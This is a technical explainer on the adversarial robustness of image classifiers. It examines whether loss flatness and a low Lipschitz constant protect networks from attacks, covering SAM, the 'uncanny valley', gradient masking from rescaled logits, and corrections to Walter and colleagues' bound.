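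Among the methods that Wu and colleagues compared, stopping adversarial training early gave the flattest loss, but other methods did better on attacked test images. The early-stopped network withstood attacks on only about 60% of its training images, so it had less robustness to carry over to new ones. Stronger weight perturbations flattened the loss further but also reduced accuracy under attack on both training and test images.

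Stutz and colleagues measured flatness instead of plotting it. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many variants of adversarial training and also included published robust models. Their main flatness measure is the average rise in the loss on attacked images when each layer's weights change at random by up to half their norm. This measure correlated at 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images, so flatter networks were generally more robust. The correlation fell to 0.54 when they instead measured the rise under the worst weight change within a much smaller range.

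The correlation was only 0.27 for flatness of the loss on clean images. Walter and colleagues measure flatness at clean images, so the correlation of 0.85 does not support their version of the argument. Stutz and colleagues also measured flatness in the weights of all layers, whereas κ covers only the last layer.

Much of the relationship seems to come from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps improving on the training images while declining on test images. The table gives error rates under AutoAttack for three of the networks Stutz and colleagues trained. Lower flatness values mean that the loss on attacked images was flatter at the end of training.

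| Training method | Average-case flatness | Error at the end of training | Error with early stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 1.21 | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| With adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 54.3% | 53.6% |
| With Entropy-SGD, which favours flat minima | 0.28 | 58.6% | 56.9% |

Weight perturbation reduces the final error by 8.5 points, but by only 1 point when training stops at each network's best epoch. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest of the 19 networks in the main comparison, but that network ranked tenth for robustness at the end of training. These results support a narrower version of Wu and colleagues' finding. Flattening the loss on attacked images reduces robust overfitting, but it adds little to the robustness that early stopping already achieves.

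### Flat minima without adversarial examples

Adversarial training flattens the loss with respect to the input, so it can't isolate the effect of flatness in the weights. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020 to improve accuracy on ordinary data, provides a cleaner test because it doesn't train on adversarially altered images. At each step, it searches for the weight change within a radius ρ that raises the loss most, then updates the network to lower the loss at those changed weights.

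In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) compared SAM with standard and adversarial training on an 18-layer network. They ran each experiment three times and attacked the networks with ten steps of PGD. The table gives the networks' CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent.

| Training method | Clean | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ2 32/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
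| Standard | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 | 51.7 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6 | 45.1 | 9.4 | 56.3 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 | 64.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 | 86.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 80.8 |

SAM improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy, and a larger ρ gave a larger gain. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack at 1/255 rose from 13.6% to 28.3%, while clean accuracy rose from 76.9% to 78.7%. But these gains are modest compared with those of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, even adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of only 1/255 gave 75.5% accuracy under attack at 2/255, compared with 15.6% for SAM, and its clean accuracy was only about one point lower than that of standard training. SAM's main advantage is that it needs less computation. It roughly doubles the computation of standard training, while ten-step adversarial training adds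 ten times the computation of standard training.

The largest ℓ∞ limit in these tests was a quarter of the standard 8/255. Ten-step PGD is also a weak test for a network that may have become flat by becoming confident. Gradients shrink when a correct prediction is very confident, which leaves the attack with less information for finding an adversarial input. AutoAttack would give a more reliable comparison.

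Wei and colleagues explain the gain with a version of the linear identity. If a layer computes Wx, adversarial training adds Wδ to the result by changing the input, and SAM adds δx by changing the weights. Wei and colleagues argue that disturbing the features in either way discourages the network from relying on fragile ones. Their example is a linear classifier that has one feature an attacker cannot flip and many weak features, each with a mean of η times the label, that an attacker can shift by ε. Adversarial training multiplies the weight on the safe feature by η/(η − ε). With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the weight doubles. By their approximation, SAM with a weight perturbation of 0.05 raises it by less than 0.2%. The two perturbations are in different units, but the model suggests why SAM's gains are much smaller than those of adversarial training. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization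 and Adversarial Training* (2024) also reports better robustness from SAM alone and gives a similar explanation.

SAM changes the whole network, so its effect on robustness could come from something other than flatness. In 2025, Walter and colleagues varied κ without retraining by multiplying the last-layer weights of a trained ResNet-18 by factors from 0.25 to 50. They first attacked the original network with 25 small PGD steps, up to an ℓ2 size of 0.025 (a twentieth of the standard limit), and it still classified 90.33% of the test images correctly. They then measured the loss of each rescaled network along the same attack paths.

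Large factors made the network flatter for most images, and the rise in loss under attack shrank towards zero. With a factor of 50, the loss in one example stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply. The flat stretch was longer for images where κ was lower at the clean image.

These results agree with the theory for loss robustness, but the rescaling cannot affect prediction robustness because it does not move the decision boundary. The comparison between images is more informative because it holds the network fixed. However, a low κ may only indicate that the network classifies an image confidently and that the image lies further from the boundary. Walter and colleagues conclude that the flat stretches are too short to prevent an attacker from flipping the label.

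## Why is flatness alone not enough?

A flat loss does not show that a prediction is correct. Walter and colleagues found that strong attacks move images into regions where the loss barely curves and the network is confidently wrong. Flatness at the clean images is not enough either, because multiplying all the network's logits by a large number flattens the loss there without removing any adversarial examples.

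### The uncanny valley

In 2024, Walter and colleagues trained four standard image networks (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They attacked the test images with ten steps of PGD at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, saved the image after every step, and computed relative sharpness (κ) and the loss at each saved image. The attack always ran for all ten steps, even if the label flipped earlier, and reduced accuracy to about 0%, according to their presentation slides.

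On CIFAR-10, the average κ rose until about the third attack step and then fell towards zero, while the loss kept rising until it levelled off in the tens. At a loss of 10, the network gives the correct class a probability of less than 1 in 20,000. All four architectures showed this pattern, and Walter and colleagues called the flat regions at the end of the attack "uncanny valleys".

On CIFAR-100, κ was already high for the unaltered images, which the paper connects with the networks' poorer test performance on this dataset. The attack again ended in a very flat region while the loss rose. The raw values of κ were also much larger, with plots extending to about 3,000 instead of 150. Part of that difference probably comes from the formula, since κ includes the squared norm of the last layer's weights, and a last layer for 100 classes has ten times as many weights as one for 10 classes.

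The valleys seem to be wide. When Walter and colleagues sampled points near the final adversarial images, κ was about 0.06 on a scale where its peak during the attack is 1. They infer that many similar adversarial examples surround each one the attack finds.

In the 2025 preprint, Walter and colleagues also estimated κ in four earlier layers of the WideResNet, using 500 images, and saw the same rise and fall. Their plots of κ extend to about 40 for the last layer but about 1,500 for the earliest of the five. This is further evidence against their claim that sharpness is always highest in the last layer. The pattern is weaker in large language models, where attacked inputs rarely reach truly flat regions.

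### Why confident mistakes look flat

Flatness alone is not enough because of the uncertainty term in κ, which sums p(1 − p) over the classes. With two classes, this term equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class.

| Probability of the correct class | Prediction | Loss | Uncertainty term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | correct | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | correct | 0.11 | 0.18 |
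| 0.50 | tie | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | wrong | 2.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | wrong | 4.61 | 0.02 |

A successful attack moves an image down the table. The uncertainty term peaks at the decision boundary, then shrinks as the network becomes confident in the wrong class. The loss differs between the two ends of the table because, unlike κ, it depends on the true label.

The 2024 paper already contained the formula for κ, but its discussion noted that the valleys had no satisfying theoretical explanation. The 2025 preprint supplied this explanation, which also fits the CIFAR-100 result, because a network that is unsure about many clean images starts the attack with a large uncertainty term.

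The peak does not have to fall exactly on the boundary, because κ also depends on the size of the features. In the two-pixel network, both features are zero when the pixels are equally bright, so κ is zero on the boundary. The published curves also average over images that cross the boundary at different steps, so "about the third step" is only approximate.

Walter and colleagues conclude that the formula suggests a confident prediction is locally more stable than an uncertain one, whereas others have blamed overconfident predictions for adversarial vulnerability. The formula's implication holds for the loss, but whether it also holds for the label depends on why the network is confident. The image may lie far from the decision boundary, or the logits may merely be large.

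### Adversarial training moves the valley further away

In 2024, Walter and colleagues repeated the measurements on WideResNets that they had trained adversarially with ℓ∞ limits from 1/255 to 8/255. They attacked these networks with 20 steps at 12/255 and with 50 steps at 24/255.

Under the smaller attack, the networks trained with limits of up to 3/255 behaved much like ordinary ones, except that κ peaked later. It peaked later still at 4/255 and 5/255. On networks trained with larger limits, the attacked images stayed in sharp regions until the attack ended. Under the larger attack, images reached flat regions on these networks too. Walter and colleagues conclude that adversarial training pushes the valley farther away but does not remove it.

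This result shows that the loss can be sharp even when a network is robust. If an attack ends where κ is high, the network's prediction is still uncertain, so the attack has not yet produced a confident mistake. The attack size of 24/255 is three times the largest training limit, so the result doesn't show that the networks fail within the range used in training.

In the abstract of their 2026 conference paper, Walter and colleagues claim more generally that robustness beyond a local neighbourhood requires the loss to "curve sharply away from the data manifold", the region of input space that realistic images occupy. The adversarially trained networks fit this description, but none of the formal results in the 2025 preprint proves the general claim.

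### Detecting adversarial examples by their flatness

If attacked images end up in unusually flat regions, it might be possible to detect them using κ. Walter and colleagues tested this on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A single threshold on κ separated clean from adversarial images with an average accuracy of 92%. Their slides describe a decision tree that used several features and reached 95% on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images. They came across the uncanny valley while building the tree.

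In 2024, Walter and colleagues argued that stronger attacks are easier to detect in this way because they move images deeper into the valley. They also expected most defences based on a network's internal representations to miss these images.

An attacker can sometimes evade the detector. Between the peak and the valley, κ falls continuously, and the label has usually flipped by then. If the clean image's κ lies in that range, an attacker can stop where the adversarial image has the same κ, and no threshold on κ will separate the two images. Walter and colleagues describe their detection results as preliminary, and they did not test the detector against an attacker trying to evade it.

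### Flattening a network by multiplying its logits

The uncanny valley shows that a network can be wrong in a flat region. By itself, it does not disprove the claim that flatness at a clean image protects that image, because the valley lies elsewhere. A counterexample to that claim must be a network that is flat at the clean images and still fragile. Scaling up the logits of any fragile network produces one.

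Walter and colleagues state this as a lemma about a whole family of sharpness scores. Let W be the network's weights and H the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that a score S satisfies

S ≤ C(1 + ‖W‖)ʳ ‖H‖ˢ

for some positive constants C, r and s. If the last layer's weights grow by a factor α, then S approaches zero as α increases, at every correctly classified image. For a score that uses only the last layer's Hessian, such as κ, the argument has four steps:

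1. If the margin at an image is m, multiplying the logits by α makes it αm. Every class other than the predicted one then has a probability of at most e^(−αm).
2. With k classes, the uncertainty term is therefore at most 2(k − 1)e^(−αm).
3. The features do not change, so the Hessian in the last layer's weights shrinks at least as fast as this bound.
4. The norm of the weights grows only in proportion to α. S is therefore at most a constant times αʳe^(−sαm), and the exponential outweighs the power of α.

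For κ, these steps never use the true label, so they apply equally to images that the network gets wrong.

The condition in the preprint has (1 + ‖H‖)ˢ where it should have ‖H‖ˢ. This makes it too weak, because a score that always equals 1 satisfies it but never approaches zero. With the correction, the lemma covers κ, the plain trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

Ordinary training, like rescaling a network by hand, enlarges the logits, so some of a well-trained network's flatness may come from confidence alone.

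Other losses share this problem with standard cross-entropy. Walter and colleagues prove that, as the network becomes certain of the correct class, the Hessian in the last layer's weights also vanishes for squared error on the probabilities and for common forms of focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that concentrates on hard examples. They exclude label smoothing, which trains the network to leave a little probability for the other classes, because their proof fails there. The conclusion still holds for κ, because the target probabilities are constants that add up to 1. They therefore drop out of the second derivative and leave the closed form of κ unchanged. Label smoothing can discourage extreme confidence, but it does not make κ a better guide to correctness.

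### Basins and take-off points

The rescaling experiment on ResNet-18 shows the same effect on real images. Rescaling leaves every decision unchanged, so every version of the network has the same 90.33% accuracy under the small ℓ2 attack.

Walter and colleagues call the flat stretch of the loss along an attack path a basin. The basin ends at a take-off point, where the loss rises sharply, which they compare to a slingshot. In the example where a factor of 50 produced a long basin, a factor of 0.5 produced none, and the loss rose from the first step.

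The two-pixel network shows why the loss rises sharply. With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−sg)), where s is the scaling factor and g is the correct class's logit minus the other class's, both before scaling. In the table, the pixels start at (0.6, 0.4), and the left one darkens by the same amount as the right one brightens.

| Change to each pixel | g | Loss, s = 1 | Loss, s = 10 | Loss, s = 50 | Prediction |
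| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | correct |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.00 | correct |
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.01 | correct |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | tie |
| 0.11 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 3.05 | 15.00 | wrong |

As the scaling factor s grows, the point on the attack path where the loss starts to rise sharply moves towards the point where the predicted label changes. In a heavily rescaled network, the width of the basin is therefore the distance to the decision boundary along that path. This also explains why the rise in loss shrank towards zero for most images. About nine in ten attacked images were still classified correctly, so a large s could remove nearly all of their loss.

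Flattening the loss this way can therefore make it robust only within the distance over which the prediction is already robust. Beyond that distance, flattening makes the loss worse, because the loss on a wrong prediction grows with s.

The other three architectures gave similar results, but on CIFAR-100, κ at the clean image was a weaker predictor of the width of the image's basin.

Changing the scale during training, unlike changing it afterwards, affects what the network learns. Walter and colleagues cite preliminary experiments by Xuan and colleagues (2025), in which a high softmax temperature improved robustness. Dividing the logits by a high temperature makes the probabilities less confident. If this result holds up, it favours lowering confidence during training rather than raising it to flatten the network.

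### Why attacks fail on a flattened network

A rescaled network can also look robust in a standard test. In another experiment, Walter and colleagues ran PGD against each rescaled ResNet-18, using ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The original network classified none of the attacked images correctly. When the network was rescaled by a factor of 100, its accuracy under attack was 93%, the same as on clean images. But the adversarial examples that PGD had found on the original network still fooled the rescaled networks every time.

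This is gradient masking, in which an attack fails because the gradients give it no usable information, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Walter and colleagues attribute the failure to the flat loss surface, but rounding is the likelier cause, because ℓ∞ PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry and takes a full-sized step however small the gradient is. When the network classifies an input correctly, the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−sm), where s is the scaling factor and m is the original margin. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero once sm exceeds about 100, which leaves PGD no sign to follow. When s is 100, a margin slightly above 1 is enough for this to happen.

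A test of whether flatness improves robustness therefore needs an attack that does not depend on the size of the logits. Dividing the logits by a constant before attacking leaves every prediction unchanged and can restore the gradients. Testers can also try adversarial examples from a less confident copy of the network, as Walter and colleagues did.

### Similar curvature, very different robustness

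Besides comparing rescaled versions of one network, which all make the same decisions, Walter and colleagues compared networks that make different decisions. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially at 8/255 and repeated the rescaling experiment with a much larger attack (50 steps, up to an ℓ2 size of 0.5). The basins had the same shape as before but were far wider. They put the difference at a factor of 20, which is also the ratio of the two attack sizes, so it is best read as a rough estimate.

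The adversarially trained network was more robust but, if anything, slightly sharper. They report a Hessian trace of about 0.6 for the ordinary network and 1.0 for the adversarially trained one. They attribute the higher trace to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence, which raises the uncertainty term even though its predictions are more stable.

Measures based on the trace combine the stability of the features with the confidence of the last layer, so high confidence can hide a feature extractor that reacts strongly to small changes in the pixels. Walter and colleagues conclude that a meaningful test of robustness has to assess the feature extractor and the last layer separately.

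## How does the argument combine flatness with a Lipschitz bound?

Walter and colleagues describe each part of the network with one number. The Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, L, limits how far a change to the pixels can move the features. Relative sharpness, κ, is the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights, corrected for the size of those weights. It limits how much the loss can rise once the features have moved. Their theorem combines the two to bound the rise in loss, which gives a radius within which the network is loss robust. The general idea is sound, but the published proof omits a term and a factor, and the formula for the radius contains algebra mistakes.

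### From pixels to features to weights

Let x be a clean image and ξ an altered version within ℓ2 distance δ of x. The theorem assumes that the alteration doesn't change the true label.

1. By the definition of L, the features move by at most Lδ.
2. Suppose the features of every clean image have a length of at least r. Relative to their own length, the features then move by some fraction Δ, which is at most Lδ/r.
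3. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Some orthogonal matrix A turns φ(x) into the direction in which the features moved, so φ(ξ) = φ(x) + ΔAφ(x).
4. The last layer is linear, so the feature change has the same effect as changing the weights from w to w + ΔwA: wφ(ξ) = (w + ΔwA)φ(x).

This is the feature-space lemma, together with the step that turns a feature change into a weight change. Both borrow from *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020), which used the same representation to link flatness to accuracy on new data. The printed proof of the lemma divides by a vector, which is not valid, but comparing the lengths of the two sides gives the same result.

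Changing each pixel of the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.4) by 8/255 gives a Δ of 0.31. The lemma's limit is 0.94, three times as large, because L = 4.24 accounts for the network's steep region. The clean and altered images are at most δ apart, so a local Lipschitz constant would also work in this step and give the exact value here.

The limit is weak for images with short feature vectors. If the two pixels are almost equally bright, both features are close to zero, and even a tiny movement is large relative to the vector's length.

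### The bound on the loss

A Taylor expansion describes a function near a point by its value, its slope and its curvature there, plus a remainder. For the loss as a function of the last layer's weights, it gives

ℓ(w + ΔwA) = ℓ(w) + Δ · (slope along wA) + ½Δ² · (curvature along wA) + remainder

Walter and colleagues handle the three terms after ℓ(w) as follows:

- **Slope.** They set this term to zero because they assume that training has brought the network to a minimum of the loss.
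- **Curvature.** The matrix wA has the same norm as w. The curvature along it is therefore at most ‖w‖² times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is no larger than the trace. Since κ is ‖w‖² times the trace, the whole term is at most Δ²κ/2.
- **Remainder.** With k classes and m features, they limit the third derivative of the loss to kmL³/4. Taylor's formula divides this by 6, which gives Δ³kmL³/24. The factor L³ stands for the size of the features. If images have a length of at most 1 and a black image has features of zero, no feature can exceed L.

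Replacing Δ with its largest possible value, Lδ/r, gives the theorem:

loss increase ≤ δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³)

Three of the six powers of L in the last term come from the movement of the features, and three from their size.

### The guaranteed radius and its cap

For a tolerance ε, the guaranteed radius is the value of δ at which the right-hand side equals ε. If the curvature term dominates, the radius is about (r/L)√(2ε/κ). As κ approaches zero, only the cubic term is left, and the radius approaches a cap of (r/L²)(24ε/(km))^(1/3). The guaranteed radius never exceeds either value.

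The table gives the radius for a network with 10 classes, 512 features, r = 1 and a tolerance of 0.5. With that tolerance, an image whose clean loss is below 0.19 keeps its label, because its loss stays below 0.69.

| κ | Radius, L = 1 | Radius, L = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.086 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.132 | 0.033 |
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.033 |

Flattening helps a very sharp network more than one that is already nearly flat. With L = 1, reducing κ from 1,000 to 100 almost triples the radius, but reducing it from 10 to 0 adds only about 6%. The gains end sooner with L = 2, because the curvature estimate reaches the cap at a κ of about 227, compared with about 57 when L = 1. Further flattening below those values achieves little unless L also falls, which is the mathematical basis for combining the two properties. Halving L doubles the radius of a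 very sharp network and quadruples that of a perfectly flat one.

With r = 1, L cannot be much smaller than in the table. A network without bias terms maps a black image to zero features, so an image of length 1 has features of length at most L, and so r cannot exceed L.

The limit on the length of the images also weakens the guarantee. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1 and can have a length of up to 55.4. Dividing every image by 55.4 satisfies the assumption but multiplies L by 55.4. If the extractor has a constant of 1 on ordinary pixel values and r is 1, the cap is only 0.0024 on the ordinary scale, where the standard ℓ2 limit is 0.5. Even r = 10 gives only 0.024. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound as a practically tight guarantee.

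### The slope does not vanish for each image

The following checks of the proof are calculations from the printed formulas, not published findings.

At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradient of that average is zero, but the gradients for individual images can still be large if they cancel out. For one image, the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights has norm ‖p − y‖ · ‖φ(x)‖, where p contains the predicted probabilities, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and φ(x) contains the features fed into that layer. Unless the features are all zero, this norm is zero only when the correct class has a probability of exactly 1, which softmax cannot produce from finite logits.

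The two-pixel network is a counterexample to the printed inequality. Suppose its training set contains 100 copies of the image (0.6, 0.4), 73 labeled "left" and 27 labeled "right". The average loss is lowest when the probability of "left" is 0.73. The network already gives that probability, so its last layer is at a minimum. Changing a copy labeled "left" by δ = 0.001 in the worst direction raises the loss by 0.0019, about six times the printed limit of 0.0003. The slope term grows in proportion to δ, while the printed terms grow with δ² and δ³, so they match it only when δ reaches about 0.003.

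The problem arises from mixing averages with individual images. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the source of the simplified measure behind κ, warned that an average can hide large changes in the loss. Its bound applies the same matrix A to all examples. If each example can move in its own direction, A may need a large norm, and the bound becomes "almost vacuous". Walter and colleagues avoid this by measuring κ and choosing A separately for each image, but they still remove the slope with an argument that holds only for the average.

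A guarantee for a whole dataset must likewise use the largest κ of any image, because the sharpest image has the smallest guaranteed radius when L and r are the same for all images. The 2024 paper refers to the minimum κ instead, but a guarantee based on that value would cover only the flattest image.

The slope term is also the only part of the expansion that depends on the true label. A confident correct prediction and a confident mistake both have a κ close to zero, so the printed bound does not distinguish them. Their slopes are very different, because ‖p − y‖ is close to 0 for the correct prediction and close to its maximum of √2 for the mistake.

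This gap can be closed when the correct class has at least half of the probability, because ‖p − y‖ is then at most √2 times Σp(1 − p), the uncertainty term in κ. The slope term is then at most √2κΔ/(‖w‖ · ‖φ(x)‖). A low κ therefore limits the slope as well as the curvature, provided that the weights and features are not very small, but no similar limit holds for incorrect predictions.

### The cubic term omits the size of the weights

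The weight change ΔwA has norm Δ‖w‖, but the printed remainder is for a change of norm Δ, so it is missing a factor of ‖w‖³.

Rescaling the features exposes the error. Dividing every feature by ten and multiplying w by ten leaves the logits, κ and the ratio L/r unchanged, so a correct bound would give the same radius. But the rescaling divides the printed cubic term by 1,000. In the table, the network with L = 1 and κ = 1 has a radius of 0.132. After the rescaling, L and r are both 0.1, and the same inequality gives a radius of 0.86.

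The printed term also includes an unnecessary factor, km. Along any direction of norm 1 in weight space, the third derivative of cross-entropy is at most about 0.27‖φ(x)‖³, regardless of the number of classes or features. This extra factor can hide the effect of the missing one. With 10 classes and 512 features, for example, the printed cubic term is still large enough if ‖w‖ is below about 16.7.

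With larger weights, the error can be substantial. One example is a linear classifier with two classes and 512 pixels, which uses the pixels as features, so L = 1. Its two weight vectors point in opposite directions and have a combined norm of 71. For one image of length 1, it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, so κ = 100. If its training set contains 100 copies of this image and 99 have the correct label, the classifier is at a minimum. For a tolerance of 0.5, the printed inequality gives a radius of 0.096, but the loss can rise by 0.5 within a distance of 0.042. Most of the discrepancy comes from the cubic term, not the missing slope.

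The 2025 preprint adds a correction for bias terms, which give a black image nonzero features. Walter and colleagues replace the L that limits the size of the features with L + C, where C is the largest of the black image's features. They report that C is about 1 in practice, then drop it because L is large in most realistic networks. But the bound is useful only when L is small. With L = 1 and C = 1, keeping the correction multiplies the cubic term by 8 and lowers the cap from 0.133 to 0.066.

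### The published formula for the radius

To get the radius from the inequality, Walter and colleagues solve the cubic equation

aΔ³ + bΔ² = ε, where a = kmL³/24 and b = κ/2

Dividing by a gives Δ³ + (b/a)Δ² = ε/a. The appendix to the 2024 paper has a/b where it should have b/a, and ε/b where it should have ε/a, which wrongly puts κ in the denominator of some terms. The solution of the cubic also uses p³/9 instead of p³/27, where p is a coefficient of the simplified equation, and the last step adds a shift that it should subtract. The 2025 preprint repeats all these errors.

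The papers summarize the result as

δ ∝ ε^(1/3)/(Lκ^(1/3)) + rkmL²/κ

The second part, which is rkmL²/(36κ) in the full formula, grows with L. This would mean that a steeper feature extractor makes a network safer, which is the opposite of what the inequality implies. For the network in the table with κ = 100, this part equals 1.4 when L = 1 and 5.7 when L = 2, whereas the inequality gives total radii of 0.086 and 0.029. At a distance of 1.4, the inequality would allow the loss to rise by about 700.

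The preprint also states the cap for κ approaching zero, which follows from the inequality but contradicts the formula printed beside it, since that formula grows without limit as κ shrinks. When curvature dominates the inequality, the radius scales with √(ε/κ), so doubling it requires reducing κ to a quarter of its original value. When the cubic term dominates, the radius scales with ε^(1/3) and hardly depends on κ. Neither rate matches the (ε/κ)^(1/3) scaling in the preprint's discussion, under which doubling the radius would require reducing κ to an eighth.

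The conference version probably has the same inequality. An online summary of the 2026 paper by Walter and colleagues gives the inequality with the factor kmL⁶ and without ‖w‖, and also removes the slope by assuming a minimum. The summary omits the closed formula for the radius, so it is unclear whether the conference version corrects the algebra.

### A corrected bound

Expanding the loss in the logits instead of the weights avoids these problems. Let D = ‖w‖Lδ, which is the furthest the logits can move. The corrected inequality is

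loss increase ≤ ‖p − y‖ · D + ½D² · Σp(1 − p) + D³/22

The first term is the slope that the printed proof omits. The second is the curvature term, with the network's uncertainty in place of κ. The third comes from bounding the third derivative of cross-entropy, which is at most about 0.27 along a direction of length 1 in the logits. Like the other checks, this inequality is a calculation, not a published theorem.

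The minimum feature length r cancels because κ contains the squared length of the features and Δ² contains its inverse. The inequality also holds without assuming that images have a length of at most 1 or that training has reached a minimum.

κ by itself no longer determines the guarantee. In the next table, L = 1, the image's features have a length of 1, κ is always 100, and two classes share all of the probability. For 10 classes and 512 features, the printed inequality gives a radius of 0.086 in every row.

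| Probability of the correct class | Norm of w | Corrected radius, ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 24 | 0.059 |
| 0.99 | 71 | 0.030 |
| 0.999 | 224 | 0.010 |

A confident network can have the same κ as a less confident one only if its weights are larger, and larger weights amplify any change in the features.

Several of the theorem's conclusions still hold after these corrections. A low Lipschitz constant combined with a flat loss limits the rise in loss near a correctly classified image. The guarantee is local, and flattening alone eventually stops helping. If the network becomes certain of the correct class while ‖w‖ stays fixed, the first two terms vanish and the radius approaches (22ε)^(1/3)/(‖w‖L), or about 2.2/(‖w‖L) for a tolerance of ε = 0.5.

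Other conclusions need revision. The cap depends on the product ‖w‖L, not on L alone, and halving L doubles the cap instead of quadrupling it. For mistakes, the bound holds only if it keeps the slope term, which is large in that case.

The correction also changes how to read the rescaling experiment, which Walter and colleagues present as support for the theorem. They multiplied the last layer's weights and found wider flat stretches around clean images. In the two-pixel network, multiplying w by 10 lowers κ at (0.6, 0.4) from 0.79 to 0.018 and, for a tolerance of 0.05, increases the true radius of loss robustness from 0.025 to 0.099. But the corrected guarantee shrinks from 0.0041 to 0.0034 because ‖w‖ has grown tenfold. The experiment shows that a lower κ can accompany a smaller rise in loss. The distance to the decision boundary explains this effect, but the corrected bound leaves it out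 because it relies on a Taylor expansion with a worst-case remainder.

### Other ways to connect the two properties

Walter and colleagues treat L and κ as separate quantities. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) instead relates flatness to input sensitivity, building on the approach of Ma and Ying, who linked small weight gradients to small input gradients. It shows that a flatter loss lowers an upper bound on how strongly a network's internal representations respond to small input changes. Flatness would then provide some of the smoothness that the theorem assumes, but only locally, so it could not replace a global Lipschitz bound.

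A theorem in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) gives conditions under which the predicted class stays the same when an attacker alters a training image and the weights also change. The theorem subtracts from the margin the largest reduction that the input change could cause. It divides the remainder by twice a local Lipschitz constant in the weights to get the weight change that the prediction can tolerate, within the region where that constant is valid. A larger attack reduces this tolerance. "Flat" here means that the label stays the same under a weight change of a certain size, not that the Hessian is small, so the result concerns prediction robustness directly.

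## Are both properties necessary?

The bound on the loss gives a sufficient condition for robustness. It does not establish whether a network is fragile when the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant or the relative sharpness (κ) is large, because such a network may be robust for some other reason. Proving that a property is necessary would require showing that every network without it is fragile, so a single robust network without it would refute the claim.

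In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Walter and colleagues describe a "need for flatness in combination with a low global Lipschitz constant". This could mean that neither property guarantees robustness by itself, or that no network can be robust without both. The second claim is stronger, and it is false even for a classifier with one weight. Whether the first is true depends on the kind of robustness and on which function has the low Lipschitz constant.

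### A classifier with one weight

Suppose the input is a single number x and the classifier computes the score s·x, where s is positive. The probability of the positive class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−sx)). The classifier predicts the positive class whenever x is above 0, whatever the value of s. An attacker must therefore move a positive example at x = 1 by at least 1 to change its predicted label.

The score changes s times as fast as the input, so the whole classifier's global Lipschitz constant L is s. With one weight and one feature, κ is s²p(1 − p)x². If s is instead a factor in the feature extractor and the last weight is 1, κ is the same and the extractor's Lipschitz constant is also s.

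The last two columns of the table give the distance within which the loss rises by no more than the tolerance ε.

| s (equal to L) | Probability of the correct class | κ | Distance to the label flip | Loss radius, ε = 0.1 | Loss radius, ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.015 | 1 | 0.86 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.23 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.439 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
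| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

L varies by a factor of 40 and κ by a factor of almost 100, but the distance to the label flip never changes. Prediction robustness therefore doesn't determine L or κ. Only the score divided by L stays the same, at 1 in every row.

### What changes under loss robustness

The scale s does affect the loss. With a tolerance of 0.1, the two flattest classifiers, those with s = 0.25 and s = 10, have the largest radii. With s = 0.25, the score barely changes with the input, so the loss changes slowly everywhere. With s = 10, the score changes sharply, but the classifier is so confident that its loss stays near zero until the input is close to the boundary. A low L is therefore not necessary for the loss to be robust to perturbations too small to bring the input that close.

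L matters more beyond the boundary. Moving the input by 1.5, to x = −0.5, raises the loss by 0.18 with s = 0.25 and by 5.0 with s = 10. Both classifiers are wrong there, but the one with the low constant is much less confident.

For this classifier, loss robustness requires the loss to have a small slope at the clean input. The loss curves upwards in x, so a change of size d in the harmful direction raises it by at least d times its initial slope, which is s(1 − p). For a tolerance of 0.1 at a distance of 0.5, the slope can be at most 0.2. The classifier with s = 1 has a slope of 0.27, so it fails. Meeting this limit is not sufficient, however. With s = 2.4, the slope is just under 0.2, but the classifier still fails because its loss curves upwards too quickly.

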